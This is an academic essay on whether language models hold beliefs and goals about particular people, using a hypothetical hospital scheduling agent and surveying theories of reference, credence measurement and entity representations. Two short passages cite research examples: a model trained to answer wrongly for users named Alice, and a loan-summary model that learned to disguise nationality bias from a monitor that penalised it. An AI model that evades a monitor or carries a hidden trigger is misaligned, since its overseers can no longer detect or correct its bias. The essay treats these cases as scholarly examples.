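The main argument for the view is that we already treat people this way. The laws of physics presumably determine what a nurse does next, but we predict it from what she believes and wants. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that beliefs and desires likewise explain some of what language models produce, such as new names for things, more easily than the details of their implementation do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal.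 We would not need to meet the pen-pal to conclude that he had a mind, so if a machine wrote equally good letters, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind just because it was a machine.

The usual objection is that something can behave as if it had a goal when it doesn't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. The same paper mentions a language model that researchers trained to give wrong answers when the user's name is Alice. The model is probably just producing a trained response to a name, even though it looks as if it has a goal about a particular person. An interpretationist can reply that a correct attribution must also predict behaviour in new situations.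 If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, it probably wasn't trying to influence the owner's beliefs.

*Representationalists* think that a system has a belief only if it contains an internal representation with the right content and the right role in its processing, so good prediction is not enough. Suppose a user mentions a personal detail and a language model refers to it later. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that an interpretationist might credit the model with a belief, while a representationalist would also look for an internal representation of that detail that the model uses.

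The best argument for representationalism is that the same behaviour can have different causes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Its summaries alone don't show whether it was planning to conceal its bias or had acquired a reflex. A lawyer who asks why the scheduling agent put Ruiz first is also asking about a cause.

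Researchers have found internal states that look like intentions. In an experiment Beckmann and Butlin describe, the language model Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" (a pattern of internal activity associated with that word) became active before Claude began the line and steered its choice of words towards "rabbit".

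But not every representation is a belief or a goal. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that language models have internal representations, and points out that a belief is defective if it is false, but some other representations are not. Someone who imagines a dragon, for example, has made no mistake. Representationalists therefore need a way to tell which representations are beliefs, and interpretationists will reply that only behaviour can settle this.

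Sceptics, whom Grzankowski and colleagues call deflationists, think it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models. One argument is that models' successes are too fragile. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we start to doubt that the student understands arithmetic. Language models have similarly passed tests of reasoning about people's beliefs, then failed when researchers slightly changed the wording. Another argument is that models' training explains their humanlike behaviour without any need for mental states.

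Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, without direct access to the letters. People make systematic mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about the Bible. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither sceptical argument decisive. They accept attributions of beliefs and desires, which they think can be understood in undemanding terms, and advise more caution about consciousness. Attributing beliefs and desires is enough for the question about Ruiz, since the lawyer doesn't need to know whether the agent is conscious.

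### Degrees of confidence

Even if models can have beliefs, we may not be able to measure them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) makes three claims about credences, or degrees of confidence.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to a model generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, most of which have nothing to do with which word comes next, so "the model is 75% confident" is not usually shorthand for the probability that the model gives to the next word. Researchers also want more than useful numbers. Many say that they want honest models, and they recognise that a model could produce accurate probabilities by imitating a well-informed person.

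Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Probes of a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. This suggests that the model has some attitude towards what the sentence expresses, but the attitude need not be belief. If a model happened to desire things that tend to be true, a probe for its desires would also predict truth.

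Their epistemic claim is that attributions of credences might generally be false even if models do have credences, because current methods may not detect them. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability that the model gives to the word "True". Counting answers has a problem that is easy to show with numbers. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score x, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how the scores become probabilities:

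p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T)

Suppose someone asks the scheduling agent whether Ruiz will need intensive care by evening. For simplicity, assume the only possible answers are "Yes", with a score of 2, and "No", with a score of 0.

| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 73% |

An auditor who asked a hundred times would get about 98, 88 or 73 yeses, depending on the temperature, which the user sets. If the agent has a degree of confidence about Ruiz, it presumably doesn't change with temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens. That removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to expect the frequency of an answer to match a degree of confidence.

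### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder look for a pattern across many answers instead of relying on any single one. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment had the higher average result.

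Each case came with 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 requiring a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in equivalent versions. For example, a model might be told to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 10%, to decide whether to screen given that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, or to decide whether to take a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Someone who weighs the expected results should say yes in all three versions whenever the probability is above 10%.

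Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case could account for all 16 answers. They call this number z, and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision j, they assumed that

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here a_j = 1 means the model answers yes, and logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), which rises as z does. The number α_j reflects how readily the model answers yes to that question, and β_j reflects how much the answer depends on z. Since β_j is positive, a higher degree of belief makes a yes more likely.

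They estimated z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models scored much lower. Using two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

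For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence that the best models have beliefs, at least in tasks like these. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. The study provides much less evidence about goals, because most of the prompts gave the models a goal.

The results can't show whether any of these beliefs is about a particular person. This is an inference from the study's design that Smolin and Wilder don't make. The kidney patients were real participants in a US health survey, but each reached the model as a nameless profile: a man of 70 with no diabetes, a body mass index of 24.4, and so on. The prompt calls him "this patient", but it would be exactly the same for a second man with the same profile. The probability of every answer would also be the same, so the two men would get the same value of z, apart from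 random variation in the answers. We would expect this whether the model had a belief about each man or only a belief about whoever has that profile.

The model's belief may be about the first man because the profile came from him, as Kaplan's origin condition would suggest. But the 16 answers would be the same without that connection. The Werewolf prompts do name players (themselves language models), such as "Jamie", but the name always comes with a transcript of the game so far. To find out whether a model's belief is tied to the name or to the transcript, someone would have to separate the two.

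### Asking the system which reading holds

An auditor could ask the scheduling agent whether it wants Ana Ruiz or whoever is at highest risk to go first. Models' statements about what they believe are some evidence of their beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that these statements pass consistency checks more often as models get larger. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the best models' stated probabilities alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of an estimate based on all the other answers. But both studies asked models about facts and cases, whereas the auditor is asking the agent about the form of its own goal.

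There are three reasons to give the agent's answer little weight. One is that people often say they want a particular person to be treated first, so a model can learn from training to say this whether or not it has that goal. Keeling and Street set aside models' reports of their own credences because models learn to mimic human language through mechanisms that differ from those behind human speech.

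Another reason is that context and role-play can change what a model says about itself. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation that had gradually led the model Qwen 3 32B to take on the character of a conscious being. They then altered the stored internal activity from the model's earlier turns, without changing any of the text. Before this change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked "who are you?", but afterward it called itself a language model every time. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it shows how much a model's self-description can depend on the character it is playing.

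*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model whose beliefs change with the context can also contradict itself without lying. If the scheduling agent tells the lawyer that it cares only about risk, and tells Ruiz's brother that it wants her to go first, we can't tell from these statements alone whether either is true.

The third reason is that the agent's words may not distinguish the two readings. People use both names and descriptions for either kind of goal, and a model trained on their writing probably does too. The auditor can explain the difference, but that helps only if the model understands it, and the little direct evidence that models do is old.

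In *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (2023), Kamath and Bradford tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on pairs of sentences such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met [pronoun]". They measured whether the model took the pronoun to refer to Mary or to the dentist. If Mary only believes that some dentist is singing, there is no particular dentist for the speaker to have met, so the pronoun should refer to Mary. "That dentist" refers to a particular dentist whatever the verb is, so replacing "believes" with "sees" should make less difference with "that dentist" than with "a dentist".

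RoBERTa's preference for Mary was 2.58 points stronger with verbs like "believes" than with verbs like "sees", and 2.89 points stronger with "a" than with "that". However, the choice between "a" and "that" did not significantly change the effect of the verb. Kamath and Bradford concluded that the model was sensitive to each clue separately but not to how they work together. It is unclear how much this method can show. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on tests of how models interpret words such as pronouns, argues that the design of such tests often limits what one can conclude from them.

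*Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) used dates instead of verbs of belief. Francis was pope then, so "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German" could be about Benedict, who was pope in 2010 (de dicto), or about Francis as he was in 2010 (de re). Since people don't change their native language, only the reading about Benedict can be true. The prompts included all the facts needed to choose the right reading. GPT-4 did best, answering 83.2% correctly when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 99% of cases where the de dicto reading was correct, but in only 67% where the de re reading was correct. When it had to answer before explaining, it almost always chose the de dicto reading.

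GPT-4 often wrongly assumed that a person had to fit the description at the earlier date. If Okafor overtakes Ruiz at noon in the hospital, a model making a similar mistake might reason that nobody can still have a goal about "the patient at highest risk this morning", because that patient is no longer at highest risk.

Neither test covers current models, and no newer test seems to measure the same ability. A related paper, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), builds on a benchmark by Suzgun and colleagues, in which models often failed to acknowledge that a user believed something when it was false. That work concerns the difference between belief and fact, not the difference between the two readings. Current models may well do better than GPT-4 did, but a model that can explain the difference between the readings perfectly could still be wrong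 about its own goal.

### The model, the conversation and the persona

"The scheduling agent" could mean the trained model, which may be running in thousands of conversations at once, or the one conversation that produced Tuesday's schedule, or the character the model plays in that conversation. If there is a goal about Ruiz, how long it could last depends on which of these has it.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, David Chalmers rejected the view that the beliefs and goals belong to the model itself in a 2025 paper on what we talk to when we talk to language models. A model in this sense is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and produces very different behaviour in different conversations. Goldstein and Lederman agree that we can't adequately predict the behaviour of a model as a whole by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

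If the trained model had attitudes, they could include a lasting preference for treating high-risk patients first. Chalmers calls an attitude dispositional if it is usually inactive but can become active, and training could produce one. But unless Ruiz appeared in the training data, as a famous person would, training can't have given the model a lasting attitude towards her in particular.

A conversation can include her record. Beckmann and Butlin use the term "virtual instance" for a model as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever computers run it. Jonathan Birch objects to this candidate, arguing that too little connects one step of a model's processing to the next for anything to persist through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model stores results from each token it processes and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 such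 links to earlier tokens. If the rabbit feature is an intention, the model keeps it through these links until the end of the line.

On this view, an attitude towards Ruiz could form at eight, when the agent reads her record, and last until the conversation ends. Wednesday's conversation would start without it. If the agent had left a note that read "Ruiz first", only the words would carry over, and a new goal would have to form from them in that conversation.

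A model that reads Ruiz's record in two separate conversations could form noticeably different beliefs about her. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which line of reasoning came before.

Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of virtual instances that each continue the conversation from the one before, even if the model changes. A goal about Ruiz could then survive a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model receives only the text and has to build its own internal states. It might finish the rhyme about the carrot with a word other than "rabbit". Similarly, a preference for Ruiz that existed only in the old model's internal activity could disappear halfway through the day.

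Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously as candidates for holding the belief or goal. A persona is a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character, such as the helpful assistant that developers train most chatbots to be. Gilg and colleagues found some evidence that preferences depend on the persona. They identified a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks its preference for a task. The direction was weakly active for writing a phishing email when the model was playing the assistant, and strongly active when it was playing an "evil" persona.

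If each persona within a conversation is a separate mind, a change of persona on Tuesday afternoon would end the morning's goal about Ruiz, or at least leave it with a mind that is no longer active. The new persona would still have access to everything the old one had stored about her, which Beckmann and Butlin count against this view. Alternatively, a persona might be one mind across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. That mind could want Ruiz to go first in a conversation that has her record, and want her to wait in another that has only the record of Unknown Female 3. Quine's Ralph could have discovered that the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach were the same person, but neither of these conversations contains both records to compare.

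## What connects a system's words and states to a particular person

A scheduling agent puts "Ana Ruiz" on the first line of Tuesday's schedule, and a nurse prints a second copy. The name refers to Ruiz on both sheets, but nobody thinks the printer has her in mind. So the name alone doesn't show that the agent's beliefs and goals are about her, and philosophers disagree about what it would take for them to be.

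### Words, speakers and attitudes

There are three claims to keep apart:

- The name "Ana Ruiz" on the schedule refers to Ana Ruiz (word reference).
- The agent refers to Ana Ruiz when it prints the name (speaker reference).
- The agent has a belief or goal about Ana Ruiz (an attitude).

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald show that a system can produce words that refer to a person without itself referring to that person or having beliefs about them. In their example, a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and a page with that sentence from a printed copy of the book blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the photocopy still refers to the poet, as it did in the manuscript and the printed book, but the photocopier doesn't refer to him and has no beliefs about him.

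Lederman and Mahowald call the reference of the biographer's own word *basic* and that of the copied words *derivative*, because the latter depends on a causal chain that leads back to a word with basic reference. They stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with basic reference.

A speaker can also refer to something their words don't fit. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green describes a neighbour who points out a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." The neighbour refers to the wolfhound, although "deerhound" is the word for another breed.

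A system can refer to someone without having a goal about them. A clerk who reads out a list of patients refers to each of them, but may not want anything for any of them. So if an auditor establishes that the name on the schedule refers to Ruiz, the lawyer still doesn't know whether the system has a goal about Ruiz.

### Four accounts of the connection

Suppose the laboratory mixes up two blood samples. The record headed "Ana Ruiz" has her name, address and date of birth, but its test results and risk score come from Ben Okafor's blood. The agent reads the record and reports, "Ana Ruiz is at highest risk." There are four main accounts of what would make this report, or the belief behind it, about Ana or about Ben.

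On the *descriptive* account, which philosophers usually trace to Frege and Russell, a name refers to whoever fits the information that speakers associate with it. In John Searle's version, the person need only fit most of that information, or the most important part.

Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Koch illustrates this in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* with the example of Martha, who has lived in isolation for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist then tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If Martha repeats this, or asks whether Obama is still alive, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false. Some descriptivists reply by changing the kind of description they rely on, but the objection has persuaded many philosophers to look for a different account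 of reference.

Kripke's alternative is a *causal chain* of name use. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him even if they can't distinguish him from fellow physicist Murray Gell-Mann. To join the chain, a speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

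Tyler Burge and Gareth Evans put more weight on a relation to the object itself. In *Belief De Re* (1977), Burge argued that a de re belief depends on a relation to its object beyond the object's fitting the believer's concepts. Seeing the object is the clearest example. Koch explains that, for Evans, a name refers to the *dominant causal source* of the information speakers associate with it. A name can therefore change its bearer without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Europeans mistakenly applied it to the island, which then became the source of most of the information they associated with the name. The information need not describe its source accurately, so a distorted report of Okafor's blood would still be information from Okafor.

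The fourth account uses *mental files*, stores in which a thinker gathers information they take to be about one individual. On the usual version, a file is about the individual it serves to gather information from, even if some of its contents are wrong. A hospital record works in much the same way, but it is outside the model.

| Account | Whom the agent's report is about |
|---|---|
| Description | Okafor, if the test results and score matter most |
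| Causal chain of name use | Ruiz, since the clerk copied the name from her papers |
| Dominant source of information | Okafor, if most of the information comes from his blood; otherwise unclear |
| Mental file | Ruiz, whose file contains a mistake |

Hospital staff would probably say that Ruiz's record contains the wrong results, which fits the chain and file accounts. On those accounts, the agent has a false belief about Ruiz (if it has beliefs), while on the descriptive account it may have a true belief about Okafor under the wrong name.

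### Whether a de re report requires a singular thought

A singular thought is a thought about one particular individual, rather than about whoever fits a description. If the captain's remark to Smith about the commanding officer's wish is strictly true, then either singular thoughts are very easy to have or, contrary to a natural assumption, a de re report of someone's attitude can be true even if that person has no singular thought.

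John Hawthorne and David Manley argue in *The Reference Book* (2012) that singular thought does not require any special relation of acquaintance with the object. James Openshaw defends an acquaintance requirement. One reason for the requirement is that, without it, people could gain singular thoughts just by inventing names, as in Kaplan's case of "Newman 1". Opponents can reply, much as latitudinarians do, that such thoughts are possible but uninformative.

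A defender of the requirement can still accept the captain's remark as true by denying that a true de re report always expresses a singular thought. Showing that a de re report about the scheduling agent is true would then not be enough for the lawyer, because the report could be true even if none of the agent's thoughts singles Ruiz out.

How strictly we define acquaintance also matters. If it means meeting someone, the agent isn't acquainted with Ruiz, but neither is a radiologist who has seen only her scans and notes. We would normally say that the radiologist has beliefs about Ruiz. If records are enough to connect the radiologist to her, the same records are enough to connect the agent to her, and the remaining doubt is whether the agent has thoughts at all.

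### Names from the training data

The best-known argument that language models cannot refer is that they receive only strings of symbols. A model trained on text has never seen or touched an apple, so it is hard to see how its word "apple" could be about apples. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the strings have a history that connects them to the things they refer to.

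They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it to someone after reading a one-sentence article that makes this claim. Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, so Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantive belief about him is true of Gödel instead. He differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

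Whether a model's words refer therefore depends on whether the model belongs to such a community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to settle the matter. The most serious doubt, in their view, is that referring may require an implicit intention to use the name in line with its history, of the kind we credit to children who couldn't explain what reference is. They leave open whether models have such intentions.

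In an early version of *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald objected that Mandelkern and Linzen moved without comment between asking whether words refer and asking whether agents refer. The objection matters because an agent may need beliefs and desires to refer, while a photocopied word can refer without them. Mandelkern and Linzen's paper now separates the two questions and addresses only the one about words.

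Koch tries to show that names in a model's output refer even if the model has no mental states. The obstacle is Kripke's condition that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. Koch considers three things this condition might require of someone who uses the name "Obama":

- a de re intention, to refer to a particular person, who is in fact Obama;
- a de dicto intention, to refer to whoever other people use the name for;
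- only the absence of an intention to use the name differently.

He rejects the de re version because it would require speakers to know whom they are referring to, and on Kripke's theory they need not. He thinks even the de dicto version requires too much for everyday use, since people mostly use names automatically. It is enough that a speaker has no conflicting intention, which is trivially true of a model without intentions.

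Learning a name also requires something to ensure that the learner's later use continues the earlier use. In people, the de dicto intention can do this. Koch argues that training does it in language models, by making the model use words as they are used in the texts. He adds that this is a contingent fact about current models, since developers could train a system to depart from human usage.

If Koch is right, a speaker can use a name that refers to someone without having any de re attitude toward that person. His argument therefore supports the claim that a model's words refer, but it doesn't settle the other two claims. He has some sympathy for the idea that a model also refers to whatever its words refer to, but he does not argue for it.

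Green agrees that models' words refer but objects that Koch overlooks the possibility that speakers need a merely implicit intention to refer, like the intentions that guide walking. If a woman who kept using the name "Barack Obama" told us she didn't intend to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she was talking about the former president, even though she would still satisfy Koch's condition for everyday use.

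Green also doubts that models use words exactly as people do in the texts the models learn from. A person may call a beach ball red because she can see it, or use words to apologise, but on Koch's own assumptions a model can do neither. This objection seems less damaging, because Koch needs only that a name refers to the same person or thing when a model uses it.

Green's own argument relies on what J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a language, following its grammar. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can still perform a phatic act with it if they are sensitive to which word is the noun and which is the verb, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. If dust settled in the shape of those letters, there would be no words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words keep their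 usual meanings.

However, the usual meaning of a name may not pick out just one person. Green considers a model whose training data use "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He says the name is then ambiguous in the model's output. A mention of the doctrine of the four causes would show that the philosopher is meant, but sometimes nothing will decide between the two.

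Jumbly Grindrod takes a more qualified position in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024). He draws on Evans's account of naming practices, which distinguishes between people who know a name's bearer and keep the practice supplied with information, and people who depend on them. On his view, a model can use a name as the dependent group does, but it cannot start a naming practice.

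### Names from the prompt

Most of this debate is about famous people. The training data probably contain nothing about the patient Ana Ruiz, but they may well mention other women with her name. If the name on the schedule got its reference from training alone, it would refer to one of those women or be ambiguous between them.

The agent instead got the name from its prompt. A clerk copied the name from Ruiz's papers into her record, the hospital's software put the record into the prompt, and the agent printed the name from it. Koch grants that a chatbot could pick up a name's reference from a message in this way. He notes that such a reference would be confined to that chat, because most chatbots don't add their prompts to their training data.

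An auditor can check this route by removing the record and running the agent again. If the name disappears from the schedule, the agent was probably taking it from the record. In Grindrod's terms, the agent depends on hospital staff who know Ruiz. But the office printer also depends on them, so this connection explains how the agent's words refer to her without showing that the agent has any attitude toward her.

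### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that even a model's words don't refer to anything. They hold that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if someone has suitable intentions, and that models don't have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first examples use ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention helped determine what she said, even though her listeners understood her differently.

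Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If a model printed these sentences without any relevant intention, nothing would determine which reading was correct. Similarly, if the scheduling agent notes, "Ruiz shares a room with Mary Lind. She can wait", then on this view there is no fact about which patient "she" refers to.

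The argument extends to words that seem unambiguous. A string of letters has a meaning only through convention, and conventions differ. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car's trunk in British English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the speaker's intention is needed to determine which convention applies.

They accept that speakers sometimes defer to others. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat is stuck in the window. The original speaker's intention then determines what she reports. But they think such cases are rare, and they deny that one can simply assume a model defers.

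Photocopies make it doubtful that a word has a meaning only if the device producing it intends that meaning. If a biography says that Shakespeare owned a bat, the word "bat" on an accidental photocopy means whatever the biographer meant by it. A name copied from Ruiz's record can get its meaning in the same way. The case for requiring an intention in the device is much stronger for a new sentence such as "She can wait", which has no original. A reply would have to show that people's intentions still determine whom "she" refers to, or that something in the model determines this as an intention would.

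### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a causal chain connects names to their bearers, but argues that this explains too little about how a model uses names. For example, a model has to treat Paris, France, differently from Paris, Texas, and the history of the word "Paris" does not explain how the model retrieves the right information in a particular sentence.

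Rhee proposes that reference works through a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of accepting correction that together allow a word or a whole discussion to converge on one thing. We can't inspect other people's thoughts of Paris, so we judge whether they are referring to the city by how they use the word, draw distinctions and respond to correction.

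Models have no perceptions or personal memories, but training converts patterns in human writing into numerical relations that are spread across the network and that context can reactivate. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. Rhee regards features inside networks that seem to represent particular entities as indirect evidence for it.

The proposal suggests useful checks on the scheduling agent, such as whether correcting Ruiz's age affects everything the agent later writes about her. But a profile alone can't determine whom the agent is referring to. Luke's profile of Peano fits Gödel better, and two patients can have the same record, as in the kidney study. We still need the causal chain to identify the person in these cases, and Rhee intends the proposal to extend the causal account.

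### "Marion Starlight"

If a model's words refer only because people used them first, a name that the model invents should not refer to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by telling GPT-4 to pick a historical person, call that person by an unrelated, made-up name, say only true things about them, and never reveal who they were.

GPT-4 wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy. Starlight played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction, the backlash that ended the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. They count the task as successful only if "Marion Starlight" is never used for him in the training data, so in a successful case the name can't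 have inherited its reference from that data.

In another proposed version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes them. Because the picture is new, nobody could have named its parts before.

People's intentions might still supply the reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

The intentions could come from the people who rate a model's answers during training. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière consider this feedback critical to whether a model's text is meaningful. However, models without this training also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect such models could perform the task well enough.

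The developers' intentions might also make a model's words refer to a particular person. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the number refers to that temperature because the maker intended the display to show the temperature. But suppose one team builds a model to measure the probability of sentences, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. If reference depended on the developers' intentions, "Marion Starlight" could refer to someone only in the chatbot's output, which would be odd because the two models are the same.

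Perhaps the user who wrote the prompt intended the invented name to refer to whoever the text best describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a machine that feeds a model random prompts and happens to produce this one. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre, even though no user intended anything. But one could say that the name refers to him in the actual case because of the user, and to nobody in the random case.

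The last possible connection is through the reader. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that standard theories of meaning are too closely modelled on human beings to fit AI systems. As Lederman and Mahowald describe Cappelen and Dever's proposal, an output's meaning depends on what someone could come to know by reading it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising of the four possibilities.

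The theory has the advantage of excluding a sentence that the wind happens to write in the sand, since a random process doesn't give a reader knowledge. But a frog might evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, so the theory seems to imply that it has linguistic meaning. Lederman and Mahowald think it doesn't, though they allow that a better version of the theory might avoid this result.

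Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the simplest explanation of GPT-4's apparently successful use of invented names is that it had intentions of its own. On the usual theory, anyone who introduces a name must intend to refer to someone with it, so apparently successful naming is some evidence of an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also hold that meaning requires intentions, but they are confident that models have none and conclude that the words are meaningless. The two pairs disagree about whether there is better evidence that the text is meaningful or that models lack intentions. Lederman and Mahowald admit that one could accept their account of ordinary names and still deny that invented ones refer.

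### Robespierre, or whoever fits

Even if GPT-4 had an intention, the intention need not have been about Robespierre in particular. Lederman and Mahowald mention two intentions that would explain the case, one to refer to Robespierre and the other to refer to whatever the name "Robespierre" refers to. GPT-4 might also have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever fits the story, without having chosen a particular person.

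The difference matters because the story doesn't clearly single out Robespierre. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just was also born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and died on the guillotine the same day. The early version of *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* includes a longer quotation, in which Starlight's pamphlet called for the rights of the third estate, the commoners of France. The most famous pamphlet on the third estate was by Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. If "Starlight" refers to whoever fits the whole story, it may refer to nobody. If GPT-4 chose Robespierre and then made a mistake about the pamphlet, "Starlight" still refers to Robespierre, as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano.

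The finished text can't show which of these happened, because a model could produce the same sentences either way. It would help to know whether the network already represented Robespierre when the name first appeared, as the feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began its rhyming line. If researchers replaced that representation with one for Georges Danton, another revolutionary, and the model then gave facts about Danton, they would have good evidence that a choice of person was guiding the description.

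A state in GPT-4 associated with the name "Robespierre" would get its content from texts whose use of the name goes back to the man himself, the kind of origin Kaplan required of a name. If GPT-4 has thoughts, it would be reasonable on this basis to say that it had one about Robespierre. Its lack of direct acquaintance with him need not rule this out, since living historians lack it too.

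## Whether a network keeps one representation for one person

A state in GPT-4 that goes with the name "Robespierre" would be a poor basis for a thought about him if it changed completely whenever a text used his nickname, "the Incorruptible". It would be no better if the network had the same state for his brother Augustin Robespierre, who went to the guillotine with him. A representation of one person has to keep to that person, much as a mental file does in a human thinker. This takes three things:

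- The representation stays much the same when the name or the context changes but the person does not.
- It differs between two people who share a name.
- It affects what the system writes or does.

In the hospital, the scheduling agent should have roughly the same representation for "Ana Ruiz" in the records and "Ruiz, A." on the bed list. If another Ana Ruiz arrives, it should represent her differently. If researchers suppressed the representation of the first Ana Ruiz, the agent should start making mistakes about her but not about Ben Okafor. If nothing changed, they might have found information about her that the agent doesn't use for scheduling.

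A network can easily meet one of these requirements by failing another. If it used a single state for all patients, that state would stay the same when Ruiz's name changed. It could also keep namesakes apart by using a new state for every mention of a person. A good measure therefore has to penalise a network both for giving different people the same state and for splitting one person across several.

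### Mentions as points in a cluster

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a state, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-2 7B) that we can treat as a point in space. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined whether the points for mentions of the same person, place or organisation lie close together and apart from the points for other entities.

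Suppose that some texts mention Barack Obama ten times. The cluster around the average position of those ten points contains eight of them, along with four mentions of Michelle Obama. In simplified form, the measure works like this:

- **Purity** is the share of the cluster that belongs to Barack Obama: 8/12, or 0.67.
- **Inverse purity** is the share of his mentions that fall in the cluster: 8/10, or 0.80.
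- **F1** combines the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

An F1 of 1 would mean that the cluster contained all his mentions and nobody else's.

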